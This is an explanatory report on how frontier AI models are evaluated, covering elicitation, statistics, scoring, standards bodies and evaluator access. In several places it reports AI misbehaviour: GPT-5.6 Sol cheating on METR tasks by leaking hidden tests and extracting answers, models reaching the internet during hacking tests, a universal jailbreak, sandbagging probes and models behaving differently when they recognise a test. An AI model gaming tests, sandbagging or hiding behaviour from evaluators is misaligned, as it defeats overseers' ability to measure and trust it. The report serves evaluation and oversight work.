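Elicitation can also make a model look better than it is. An evaluator who tries fifty prompts and reports the best score has partly selected for luck. The International Network calls this error one of the most common and consequential in elicitation. It recommends dividing the tasks into three separate sets. Evaluators explore with a handful of tasks, adjust their prompts and settings on another 70% to 80%, and use the last 20% to 30% only once, for the score they report. These proportions are a rule of thumb.

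More elicitation makes comparisons harder. When AISI tracks progress over time, it limits models to 2.5 million tokens, because without the limit the latest models succeed too often for it to calculate a trend. The limit is sensible for that purpose, but it is wrong for deciding whether a model is safe to release because, as AISI acknowledges, it understates what models can do.

### The test environment

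A model that can run code needs an isolated computer to run it on. If the evaluator leaves an answer file on that machine or gives it an unnecessary internet connection, the model may find the answer instead of solving the problem. Poor isolation can also put other people at risk. In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had reached the public internet during hacking tests at two outside partners, in incidents separate from the one at Hugging Face.

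The test environment also has to resemble the place where the harm would happen. AISI built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that a model must take over in 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that this would take a human about 20 hours. In April 2026, its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model was the first to complete the attack. But nobody was defending the network, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but could not tell whether it would succeed against a well-defended one.

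Failures should be interpreted with the same care. Mythos Preview did not complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which focuses on the control systems of industrial equipment. It got stuck on the ordinary office computers along the way, so the test showed very little about its skill with industrial systems.

### Human baselines

A score of 10% could be poor or alarming, depending on how well people do on the same tasks. Evaluators therefore need a human baseline, and the people in it have to match the threat model. Novices were the right comparison for Hong and colleagues' biology trial, but evaluators testing whether a model could replace an expert need to compare it with experts. They also have to decide how long participants get, whether they may use the internet, and how to keep them motivated.

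Human baselines are often weaker than they look. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks in its main hacking collection and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Only six of the tasks take eight hours or more, and AISI has few human timings for those. These long tasks matter most for testing the newest models, so the estimates are weakest for those models.

### Repeated runs and confidence intervals

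A model can succeed at a task on one run and fail it on the next, because its answers are partly random. A single run can therefore overstate or understate its ability, so evaluators repeat the test and calculate a confidence interval, a range of success rates consistent with the results. They usually use a 95% interval, which means that if they repeated the whole experiment many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true success rate.

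The textbook formula for a model that succeeds in a share p of n runs is

p ± 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

This works well for large samples and badly for small ones. If a model fails all ten of its runs, the formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%, as though ten failures had proved that success was impossible. The Wilson interval avoids this. With z = 1.96, its midpoint and half-width are

midpoint = ( p + z²/(2n) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

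half-width = z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

ISED gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. Its 95% interval runs from 74% to 89%, which agrees with the Wilson formula. Another model that answers 87 correctly has an interval from 79% to 92%. The two intervals overlap so much that the models may be equally good.

AISI's network attack is a harder case, because each run is long and there were few of them. In April, Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 runs. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of the same model had completed it in 6 of 10. These are too few runs to conclude that the success rate doubled. The Wilson interval is about 11% to 60% for the first result and about 31% to 83% for the second. Two intervals can overlap even when there is a real difference, so it is better to test the difference directly. By Fisher's exact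 test, a standard method for small samples, a gap at least this large would appear about 37% of the time if the two versions were equally able. To have an 80% chance of telling a true rate of 30% from one of 60%, AISI would have needed roughly 40 runs of each version.

The newer version was probably better, judging by other evidence. It also completed Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 runs. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes the April version of Mythos Preview as much stronger than the early one, and thinks people disagreed about the model's hacking ability partly because they were talking about different versions. Readers of a test report therefore need to know which version was tested, as well as the name "Mythos Preview".

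AISI also reported that the earlier version completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Counting steps provides more information from each expensive run than counting only full completions, though late steps may be much harder than early ones.

### When nothing goes wrong

Safety tests often end with no failures at all. Suppose that the true chance of failure is p and the runs are independent, which means that the result of one has no bearing on the others. The chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest failure rate that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time is

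p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

If a test produces no failures in n runs, the "rule of three" puts the upper 95% confidence limit on the true failure rate at about 3/n. With no failures in 10 runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 26%, though the rule gives 30% because it is less accurate for small n. With no failures in 300 runs, it could be as high as 1%. Even at a 1% failure rate, someone who made 100 independent attempts to get past a safeguard would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

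All of these formulas assume that runs are independent, but in AI testing they often aren't. A bug in the test environment can spoil every run in the same way. Runs of the same task also tend to have similar results. If an evaluator runs 10 tasks 10 times each, and the correlation between runs of the same task is 0.5, the standard correction is to divide the 100 runs by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5, which leaves the equivalent of about 18 independent runs. AISI accounts for this in its hacking trend by repeatedly resampling both the tasks and the runs at random and checking how much the result changes. No such method can help with The Last Ones by itself, because ten runs on one network don't show how much success varies between networks.

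The rule of three covers only attempts like the ones in the test. Attackers break this assumption most, because they learn from each attempt. When AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, its experts found a single "universal jailbreak", a way past the safeguards that worked on all the malicious hacking requests OpenAI had supplied. A thousand failed attempts with ordinary prompts would have given an upper bound of about 0.3% on the success rate, but that bound would not have applied to the jailbreak.

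### Scoring

Someone also has to decide what counts as success. METR (2026) faced this problem in June when it measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

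METR detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol more often than by any public model it had tested using the same basic agent software. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its early submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the result in three ways.

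| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Counting cheating as failure withholds credit for work the model didn't do, but the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had tried. Counting it as success is wrong if the test is meant to measure whether the model can write software, but finding a hole in the test environment is evidence that it can break into computer systems. Leaving the attempts out is a compromise, but it left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

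METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, because other benchmark scores, supplied by OpenAI, and the general trend in AI suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. The conclusion may still be right, but it rested less on independent measurement than a reader might expect from an outside evaluation.

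A similar problem had arisen with the earlier GPT-5.4. According to OpenAI's playbook, METR first estimated about 13 hours for that model, but the estimate fell to about 6 when human reviewers removed the successes that came from cheating.

Even without cheating, the scoring rule can change the reported success rate. A model that succeeds in 30% of single runs will succeed at least once in five independent runs about 83% of the time. The 83% figure is more relevant to an attacker who can keep trying, and the 30% figure to an employer who needs the job done the first time.

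Evaluators often have another AI model grade long written answers, because human grading is slow and expensive. The grader can make systematic mistakes, such as counting a cautious answer as a refusal, and running more tests will not average these out. The International Network therefore asks evaluators to check the automatic grades against human ones on a representative sample.

### Models that recognise a test

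As the California report warned, a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can spot a test. Each model was given 746 transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked to tell them apart. The score is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models each scored higher than the same company's older ones, so models released since may well score higher still.

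These scores measure how well models recognize a test when asked to look for one. They don't show how often models check for one unprompted, or act on what they conclude. The scores also depend somewhat on the choice of transcripts. Li and colleagues found that about 11% of the variation in how test-like the real conversations seemed came from which model had written them.

Testers can't reliably tell whether a model has recognized a test by reading what it writes. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined the internal activity of six models that anyone can download and found a signal in each that distinguished tests from ordinary use fairly well. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's outputs contained no sign that the model thought it was in a test, and the internal signal barely predicted which outputs did contain such a sign.

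Researchers disagree about how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that models behave little differently when they state that they are being tested. Zvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's report on that model, which found that suppressing the internal signals associated with recognising a test made the model modestly more willing to cooperate with misuse. Anthropic suggested that the model may behave somewhat worse in real use than in tests, but also that suspecting a test may be part of how it spots misuse.

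A model's suspicion that it is being tested can be enough to spoil the test. Heidari and colleagues report that one outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a frontier model because the model mentioned being tested so often. Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly, by leading it to believe that high scores might block its release or cause its developer to remove some of its knowledge. The model answered correctly anyway, but in 52% of these cases its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected a test of its intentions. The result is some evidence against sandbagging, but the model might have behaved better because it suspected a test.

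When a model recognises a test, some kinds of result are undermined more than others. If it breaks into a network without cheating, it has the ability, whether or not it knew that the network was fake. Good behaviour and low scores are less trustworthy, because a model that recognises the test could produce either on purpose. These are also the results that a developer needs to argue that its model is safe. More realistic tests and records of what models do in actual use should help. Evaluators who can examine a model's internals can repeat Anthropic's experiment, but most outsiders don't have that access.

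### What evaluators should report

Published guidance consistently recommends that evaluators report the test's purpose, the model version and settings, the scoring method, and anything that might have distorted the result. The International Network also wants them to keep full records of the output from the model and any automatic grader, along with the exact version of the test code, so that someone can later work out what happened.

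The guidance differs most on how to report uncertainty and conflicts of interest. ISED proposes confidence intervals for almost all evaluations and asks evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer. The International Network accepts any appropriate measure of uncertainty. OpenAI's playbook recommends neither confidence intervals nor a statement of conflicts of interest. Both omissions are unfortunate because others evaluate OpenAI itself.

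OpenAI is more demanding about the set-up. It wants reports to give the tools, tokens, time and number of attempts and, where relevant, the expected cost of each success. A model that succeeds once in fifty tries may be a serious danger if each try costs a few dollars, which the success rate alone would not show. OpenAI also wants evaluators to describe how they looked for cheating, contamination, refusals and sandbagging, and how confirmed cases changed the score.

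OpenAI asks evaluators to run its models at least once through Codex, its own coding tool, so that they don't underestimate what ordinary users can do with the models. That makes sense for testing one OpenAI model, but OpenAI also offers a version of Codex as a common tool for comparing models from different companies. Those comparisons deserve some caution, because OpenAI's models may well be better suited to Codex than their rivals.

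The documents also differ in scope. The International Network's guide deals with automatically graded tests and leaves out tests of agents, attacks on safeguards, trials with human participants and the interpretation of results. It therefore doesn't fully cover either the network attack or METR's measurement, which are among the tests that matter most. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the Network's next guidance will pay particular attention to agents. OpenAI covers agents and safeguards, but not how outsiders should test whether a model has harmful tendencies, so neither document currently offers much help to an evaluator who wants to test an agent for them.

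Full disclosure would sometimes do harm. ISED recommends openness by default, but would withhold dangerous material, working attack methods and a large share of the test questions. It suggests different versions for different readers. The public would get enough to understand the result, governments and other trusted bodies could see more sensitive material, and the developer would get the details it needs to fix its model. When evaluators can't publish a set of questions, they can still describe how they wrote and checked it.

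Readers also need to know if the evaluator needed someone else's approval to publish. METR opens its post on GPT-5.6 Sol by disclosing that it worked under a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result. It adds that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

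## What the existing written standards require

Evaluators can follow or ignore guides such as OpenAI's playbook. Formal standards have more authority, because national standards bodies vote on them, outside firms certify companies against some of them, and laws can refer to them. But as of early December 2026, none of the main formal standards for AI sets a score that a frontier model must reach. They mostly describe how an organisation should manage AI or plan its tests, and let it decide which results are good enough.

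### How a formal standard is made

Most international AI standards come from SC 42, a joint committee of ISO and IEC whose members are national standards bodies. A project begins when someone proposes a standard and enough members vote to start work and offer experts. A working group writes a draft, and the committee circulates it for comments until it reaches consensus, meaning no important party still firmly opposes a substantial point. All the national bodies then have 12 weeks to vote and comment on a near-final text, and they vote again if it needs technical changes. The standard passes if at least two-thirds of the committee's voting members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. The whole process usually takes about three years.

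Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing standards for the EU's AI Act through a joint committee called JTC 21. The European Commission requested the standards in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, which the bodies missed. A Council of the European Union timeline gives August 2026 as the new deadline. The first standard, EN 18286, was open to national bodies for votes and comments from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026, according to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its legal effect to 14 October.

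The standard took legal effect 41 months after the Commission requested it. GPT-4 had been out for two months at the time of the request. By the time the standard took effect, OpenAI had released Astra, which can break out of a well-defended browser.

Standards bodies try to include many people, which is one reason for the delay. The Commission's research centre, the JRC, noted in 2024 that the request required CEN and CENELEC to involve small companies and civil society as well as large firms. Smith counts 17 outside organisations that could comment on the committee's drafts, including a trade union confederation and the consumer group ANEC. Some critics want more openness, and one complained to the European Ombudsman after questioning the Commission about CEN and CENELEC's transparency rules and the range of experts on the committee.

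In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up their work on standards. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that a draft with a positive first vote could skip the final one, and that the committee would deal with any comments in the next version. The law firm CMS reported that several committee members thought the faster procedure could undermine consensus. EN 18286 still seems to have had a final vote, which closed on 11 June according to its catalogue entry, CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

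The members' concern was reasonable, because skipping the vote can mean publishing a text with known faults. But EU lawmakers wrote in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, that late standards had helped make compliance with the AI Act more burdensome than expected. They postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for some uses and 2 August 2028 for AI safety components in regulated products, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains.

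### ISO/IEC standards on management and testing

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an "AI management system", a set of policies, responsibilities and procedures for organisations that develop or use AI. An organisation that adopts the standard must write an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks of its AI and the effects on people, and choose measures to address them. It must also audit itself, have senior managers review the results, and correct any problems.

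The standard lists controls, and an organisation must justify leaving any of them out. One control is to define and document how the organisation verifies and validates its AI systems, including the criteria, which the organisation chooses itself. Under a similar rule, a coffee-pot factory would need a written heat test and records of using it, but could choose the maximum temperature.

Outside auditors can certify an organisation to ISO/IEC 42001. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year. The public can usually see the certificate but not the auditors' report.

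The ISO/IEC documents on testing are closer to what evaluators do. The ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 series covers software testing in general, including how to plan and document tests, and a 2020 technical report in the series gives guidelines for testing AI. SC 42 has since begun a separate series on testing AI, ISO/IEC 42119. ISO/IEC TS 4213 covers how to measure the performance of models that sort things into categories, such as X-rays with and without signs of disease. A laboratory can use it to calculate and compare error rates, but it doesn't set a maximum acceptable rate.

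An outsider with the test records can check whether a laboratory followed such a method, which is an advantage over a management standard. But a frontier model rarely has such a short list of possible answers.

### NIST's framework and its "zero draft"

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is voluntary guidance for organisations of any size. It divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Roughly, an organisation assigns responsibility, works out where its AI could do harm, assesses those risks and acts on them. The framework also lists qualities of trustworthy AI, such as safety, reliability and security. NIST doesn't certify anyone against it, so a company can claim to follow it after doing a lot of this work or very little.

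NIST is revising the framework. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Removing them would not turn the framework into a test. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page also lists a 2024 supplement on generative AI and an April 2026 concept note for a supplement on critical infrastructure.

NIST's "zero draft" on testing, evaluation, verification and validation is more relevant to outside evaluators. A zero draft is a proposal that NIST writes with public input before a standards body starts work, hoping to speed up the formal process and involve more people. NIST's *Outline* (2025) distinguishes the four activities in the title. Evaluation is the general term for judging something against defined criteria. Testing is evaluation that follows a strictly specified, repeatable procedure. Verification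 is checking whether a product meets its specification, and validation is checking whether it suits its intended use. For example, a coffee pot built exactly to a bad design would pass verification but fail validation.

The planned standard would not set pass marks or prescribe test methods, because NIST thinks the field is changing too fast. NIST instead wants a framework that helps organisations choose their own tests. Organisations using it would start from their objectives, turn these into something measurable, and take account of technical limits and budgets. NIST's example of a bad choice is testing only the model when the objective is the security of the whole system.

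NIST is more demanding about documentation. Evaluators would have to explain how they chose their objectives and measurements, what they could and could not measure, how uncertain and general the results are, and how soon they might go out of date. NIST also wants evaluators to explain their choices in more detail than other fields might require, and it plans guidance on the independence of assessors. Such a report would be very useful to an outsider if the organisation shared it.

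All this is still a plan. NIST had an outline on testing but no draft text when it updated the project's page on 30 July 2026, 16 months after announcing the project. Dunietz, the head of NIST's AI standards group, describes the text as still in progress in the 2026 presentation *AI Standards Zero Drafts*. By the July update, NIST had released a zero draft on a different subject, how companies document their models and data (ANSI, *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation*, 2026).

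Once the testing draft is ready, NIST will submit it to the American committee that deals with SC 42. If that committee proposes the draft and SC 42 accepts it, the usual process begins, and NIST will have no more influence than any other contributor. If NIST submits the draft in 2027 and SC 42 takes the usual three years, the standard will appear around 2030.

In the meantime, NIST is publishing its own guidance, which it can finish without an international vote. A January 2026 draft on automated benchmarks recommends them mainly for stable tasks with verifiable answers, according to Kristen Smith's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark* (2026). In August, NIST released a draft method for organisations to build their own evaluations. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) contrasts this approach with "one-size-fits-all tests".

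The newest draft, from 24 November, is about "uplift", the extra ability that AI gives its users, which Hong and colleagues measured in their biology trial. NIST announced the draft in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. NIST's AI centre, formerly CAISI, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

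### The European standards

EN 18286 covers quality management for companies that provide high-risk AI systems, such as software for hiring or law enforcement. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) lists governance, documentation and control of the system throughout its life among the standard's subjects. EN 18286 and ISO/IEC 42001 are both used to judge how a company works, but EN 18286 has a narrower purpose. Smith explains that "quality" in EN 18286 means compliance with the whole AI Act, while ISO/IEC 42001 gives a company much more freedom to set its own aims.

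EN 18286 also has a legal effect that ISO/IEC 42001 lacks. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews a finished standard and, if it matches the Act, lists it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows a listed standard gets a "presumption of conformity", which means that authorities assume it meets the legal requirements that the standard covers. For EN 18286, these are mainly the quality-management duties in Article 17.

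CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) describes the standard as turning the law into "practical processes which can be verified". An outsider with access to a company's records can check whether the company follows its procedures. But the standard doesn't set a maximum error rate for hiring software, and a single standard could hardly set such limits for every kind of high-risk system.

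Other standards in the series are still drafts. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), or prEN 18228, and its cybersecurity standard, *prEN 18282*, both went out for votes and comments in May 2026. The cybersecurity standard is due to be published in January 2027. It is meant to provide objective criteria for deciding whether a protective measure adequately deals with a weakness. If the final text includes them, an assessor will be able to judge both whether a company has a procedure for choosing a protection and whether the protection works.

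None of this work sets tests specifically for frontier models. The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, and their developers can use a Code of Practice to show that they comply.

| Text | Status in late 2026 | What it judges | Pass marks for models | Evidence to keep | Can an outsider check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Published in 2023 | Management | None | Policies, risk and impact assessments, internal audits | Yes, through certification |
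| ISO/IEC testing documents | Several published, more planned | How testers work and measure performance | None | Test plans, methods and results | Yes, with the test records |
| NIST's risk framework | In use since 2023, under revision | Management | None | Left largely to the organisation | No certification by NIST |
| NIST's zero draft on testing | Outline only, as of July | How organisations plan and report tests | None planned | Objectives, methods, uncertainty and reasons for choices | Undecided |
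| EN 18286 | In legal effect since October | Management | None | Procedures and records covering the system's whole life | Yes, with the company's records |
| prEN 18228 and prEN 18282 | Drafts | Risk management and cybersecurity | Undecided; prEN 18282 promises objective criteria | Undecided | Undecided |

### What a certificate shows about a model

In January 2025, Anthropic announced that an accredited body had certified it to ISO/IEC 42001. The certificate means that outside auditors examined how the company manages AI, within the scope stated on the certificate, and found that it met the standard. They would have interviewed staff and sampled records, perhaps to check whether Anthropic had assessed a product's risks before launch and fixed problems found in its own audits.

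A customer can't learn from the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate whether Mythos 5, which Anthropic described in a system card 17 months later, could help someone develop a new biological weapon. The standard's audits don't require auditors to test the model, repeat the developer's tests or judge whether the developer did enough elicitation. The yearly audits check that the management system still works, and a new model doesn't need a new certificate.

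The certificate also wouldn't show whether Anthropic set its threshold in the right place. When the company reworded CB-2 in May 2026, an auditor would have checked whether the right people had approved and recorded the change, but a company can do all that and still weaken its threshold. To judge the new wording, the auditor would need to know a good deal about biological weapons and the evidence from the tests, and the standard doesn't require auditors to have that knowledge.

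The certificate still has some value because it makes a company less likely to leave out which version of a model it tested, or to have nobody responsible for acting on a bad result. A company with either failing is unlikely to produce trustworthy evidence. But anyone who needs to know about a particular model should ask for that model's test results and the certificate's scope.

### The case for separate guidance on general-purpose models

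The Frontier Model Forum (2025), in comments on NIST's outline, argued that general-purpose models need separate guidance. It compared them with a model that diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays. That model takes one kind of image and gives one of a few answers, so people know in advance what it can get wrong. Testers can collect X-rays from patients whose diagnosis is certain and count the errors. A general-purpose model can take almost any request, and nobody can list everything it might be able to do.

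The developers' safety frameworks deal with this partly through threat models, which the Forum considers much more sophisticated than those used for other AI. It asked NIST to add an appendix on such practices to supplement the existing ISO/IEC standards. It also wanted NIST to distinguish tests of models from tests of deployed systems, since some risks appear only in particular uses. For dangers such as biological weapons, it asked for guidance on working with specialists and on measuring how much risk a model adds beyond that of existing tools.

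The Forum also pointed out that a company may test a system to improve it, while an assessor tests it to decide whether it conforms to a standard. It asked NIST to clarify whether the draft covered both. The difference matters for outside testing because developers can use results that are too rough to support a certificate.

The Forum is right that a standard for every kind of AI will offer little guidance on the hardest problems with frontier models. But it recommended that NIST draw on the Forum's own reports, which describe what its members already do. If NIST followed them closely, developers could meet the new guidance without changing much. NIST would do better to treat the reports as one source, and to ask outside evaluators where the developers' practices fall short.

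The comparison with X-rays shows that nobody can write a complete test for a general-purpose model, but a standard can still set a limit for one known danger. Hong and colleagues didn't need to know everything their models could do to measure whether novices succeeded more often when using them.

### Box-ticking or pass marks

One criticism of process standards is that they turn into box-ticking. An auditor confirms that a company appointed a risk officer, filled in its forms and held its review meetings. If the company sets its own criteria, it can choose ones that are easy to meet. Employees may also put more effort into records for the auditor than into finding out whether the model is dangerous.

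Defenders of process standards reply that fixed pass marks would soon be out of date, and the record of AI benchmarks supports them. Suppose SC 42 had decided in 2024 to write a standard requiring a certain score on SWE-bench Verified. After the usual three years, the standard would have appeared in 2027, a year after OpenAI gave up on the benchmark because of faulty tests and contamination. A safety benchmark could fail in the same ways. Naming it in a standard might speed up contamination, because every developer would have a reason to train on similar questions.

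But this is a better argument against fixed tests than against fixed limits. The maximum temperature for a coffee pot's handle depends on how easily skin burns, so it can stay the same for decades even as laboratories replace their thermometers. A limit on how much a model may raise a novice's chance of making a virus would also be based on harm to people, so it wouldn't need to change with every new model. The tests would need to change, because models improve and evaluators find better ways to use them.

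A standard could therefore set the limit, the burden of proof and the records a developer must keep, and leave the choice of tests to a shorter document that experts revise every few months. Researchers would still have to agree on the limit, and the biology trial shows how hard it can be to measure whether a model exceeds it. Whoever revises the tests could also weaken the standard without changing the limit, by choosing tests that dangerous models pass. The standard would have to specify who may change the tests and require them to publish their reasons, and developers shouldn't have the deciding vote.

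## What evaluators may see, and what they can conclude from it

Even when a standard specifies the test and the limit, the developer usually decides the evaluator's access level, which is how much of the model, its training and the developer's records the evaluator may use, and for how long. The same questions can produce opposite verdicts at different access levels.

Suppose a developer claims that its model can't give novices expert-level help with growing a dangerous virus. Evaluators have 200 questions about the laboratory problems a novice would run into, and trained specialists answer 60% of them correctly. The developer and the evaluators agree that the claim fails if the model does as well as the specialists. The scores below are invented, but they illustrate errors that real evaluators make.

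### From the public product to the company's records

Anyone with an account can put the questions to the finished product. It refuses 180 of them and answers 12 of the other 20 correctly, a score of 6%. The evaluators can conclude that the product, as sold that week, gave little help, but not that the model lacks the knowledge, because its safeguards may be hiding it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) adds that public products limit how many requests a user can send, which may leave evaluators with too few results for sound statistics. Tests of a released product also come too late to keep a dangerous model off the market.

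The developer can instead switch off the filters and provide a version of the model without the training to refuse. This version answers 70 questions correctly, or 35%. The test no longer gives a false negative by missing this dangerous ability, and evaluators can test a claim about the model itself. The gap between 6% and 35% also measures how much the safeguards achieve and how much an attacker would gain by getting past them.

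Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Suppose a model answers 70 of 200 questions correctly. If evaluators can read its reasoning, they may find that it worked out the right answer to another 30 questions but then gave a different one. The model could therefore answer at least 100 of the questions, or 50%. Visible reasoning can also expose a false positive, such as a correct answer that the model copied from a file left in the test environment. Reasoning that shows no sign of a problem is weaker evidence, because Heidari and colleagues found that models rarely mention a suspicion that they are being tested.

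The access described so far is "black-box", meaning evaluators see only what the model writes. "Grey-box" access also gives them a partial view of the model's workings, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts, evaluators who ask 100 times have about a 10% chance of seeing it. With the word probabilities, they could calculate the 0.1% probability of that answer directly, at least if it is short and they know its wording in advance.

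Grey-box access can also include fine-tuning, or training the model further on the evaluators' examples. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that prompts miss, and it tests the claim that a determined user couldn't bring them out. That claim matters most for models that customers are allowed to fine-tune. In the example, the score rises to 128 correct answers, or 64%, and the developer's claim fails. The evaluators have to keep the test questions out of their training examples, or they may teach the model the knowledge they are testing for.

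With "white-box" access, evaluators can work with a model's full internals, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its activations (the signals inside the network as it handles a question). This lets them test for hidden behaviour, such as sandbagging or a backdoor, which is a behaviour that appears only in response to a secret trigger. Evaluators who can only prompt the model would need to guess the trigger. In the example, evaluators suppress the signals associated with recognising a test and the score stays at 64%, which is some evidence against sandbagging. Most of the evidence that white-box methods work comes from models that anyone can download. According to Charnock and colleagues, no outside evaluator had tried these methods on a closed model as of January 2026.

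Seeing the developer's training data can change the evaluators' conclusion again. Suppose the data contains 24 of the 200 questions with their answers, and the model got all 24 right. Without those questions, its score is 104 out of 176, or 59%, just below the specialists' 60%. The evaluators have avoided a false positive, but the margin of error is about 7 percentage points either way, so they should report that the model did about as well as the specialists.

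Records of the developer's own tests can reveal the opposite error, for example if its staff used better tools and reached 70%. In 2025 METR received much less than such records. OpenAI attested that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results, and METR had to rely on that statement.

Finally, evaluators can interview staff to check whether the company did what its documents describe. An engineer might mention that the company loosened a filter after the test, in which case the 6% result no longer applies to the product. Brundage and colleagues call this "configuration drift". They also warn of "portfolio blindness", where auditors examine a public model and never learn about a riskier one the company uses internally.

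Even if every score had stayed well below 60%, the evaluators could only have listed the methods they tried and reported that none got expert help from the model. That would not prove that the model cannot help, but it would be stronger evidence if they had tried fine-tuning than if they had only typed questions into the public product.

### What counts as "appropriate" access

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models calls for developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define what that means in practice. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access and match them to three standards in the Code.

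| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Standard in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, with versions that lack safeguards, and visible reasoning | The model's standing instructions, outlines of its training data and safeguards, and statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days | "Best practice" |
| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning, word probabilities and the filters' responses | Adds detailed methods of internal tests and more settings | At least 20 business days | "The state of the art" |
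| AL3 | Adds full access to activations and filters, and more flexible fine-tuning | Adds full internal reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days | "More innovative" |

They suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, and AL2 for models significantly more capable than their predecessors. AL3 might suit a model whose release depends on the test results. They think developers could offer AL2 today without much risk to security.

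The match with the Code is their own interpretation, and they acknowledge that others may read it differently and that following best practice may not be enough to comply. They based the levels partly on what companies had disclosed about their current arrangements, so "state of the art" largely means what some developers have already allowed. That may be less access than a particular claim requires. For example, an evaluator needs white-box access to rule out a backdoor, even if no company has ever granted it.

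The definitions of the access levels are not yet settled either. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) adopted the three levels four months later but moved a model's full reasoning and its standing instructions from AL1 to AL2. If a report mentions only "AL1 access", readers cannot tell whether the evaluators could read the model's full reasoning, so evaluators should list what they received.

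### Time before release

The 20 business days come from the Code, which treats that as enough for most evaluations. Outside evaluators have often had much less time. They had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5, roughly a quarter of the time specified even for AL1, the lowest of the three levels.

According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with one to three weeks can usually find only obvious weaknesses. They can run public benchmarks and tests they have already built, but they rarely have time to adapt them to a new model or to repeat a test that went wrong. They may therefore miss a problem, and the result may be mistaken for evidence of safety. Apollo Research, for example, found low rates of deception in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but was concerned that the model might have recognised the tests. Evaluators need follow-up experiments to tell whether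 a model is honest or only behaves well because it suspects it is being tested, and these are difficult to fit into a few days.

Other kinds of access can make up for some of the lost time. Word probabilities reduce the number of runs that evaluators need, and good documentation saves them from rediscovering what the developer already knows. But evaluators can't make much use of a large archive if they have no time to read it, and white-box methods generally take longer than ordinary prompting.

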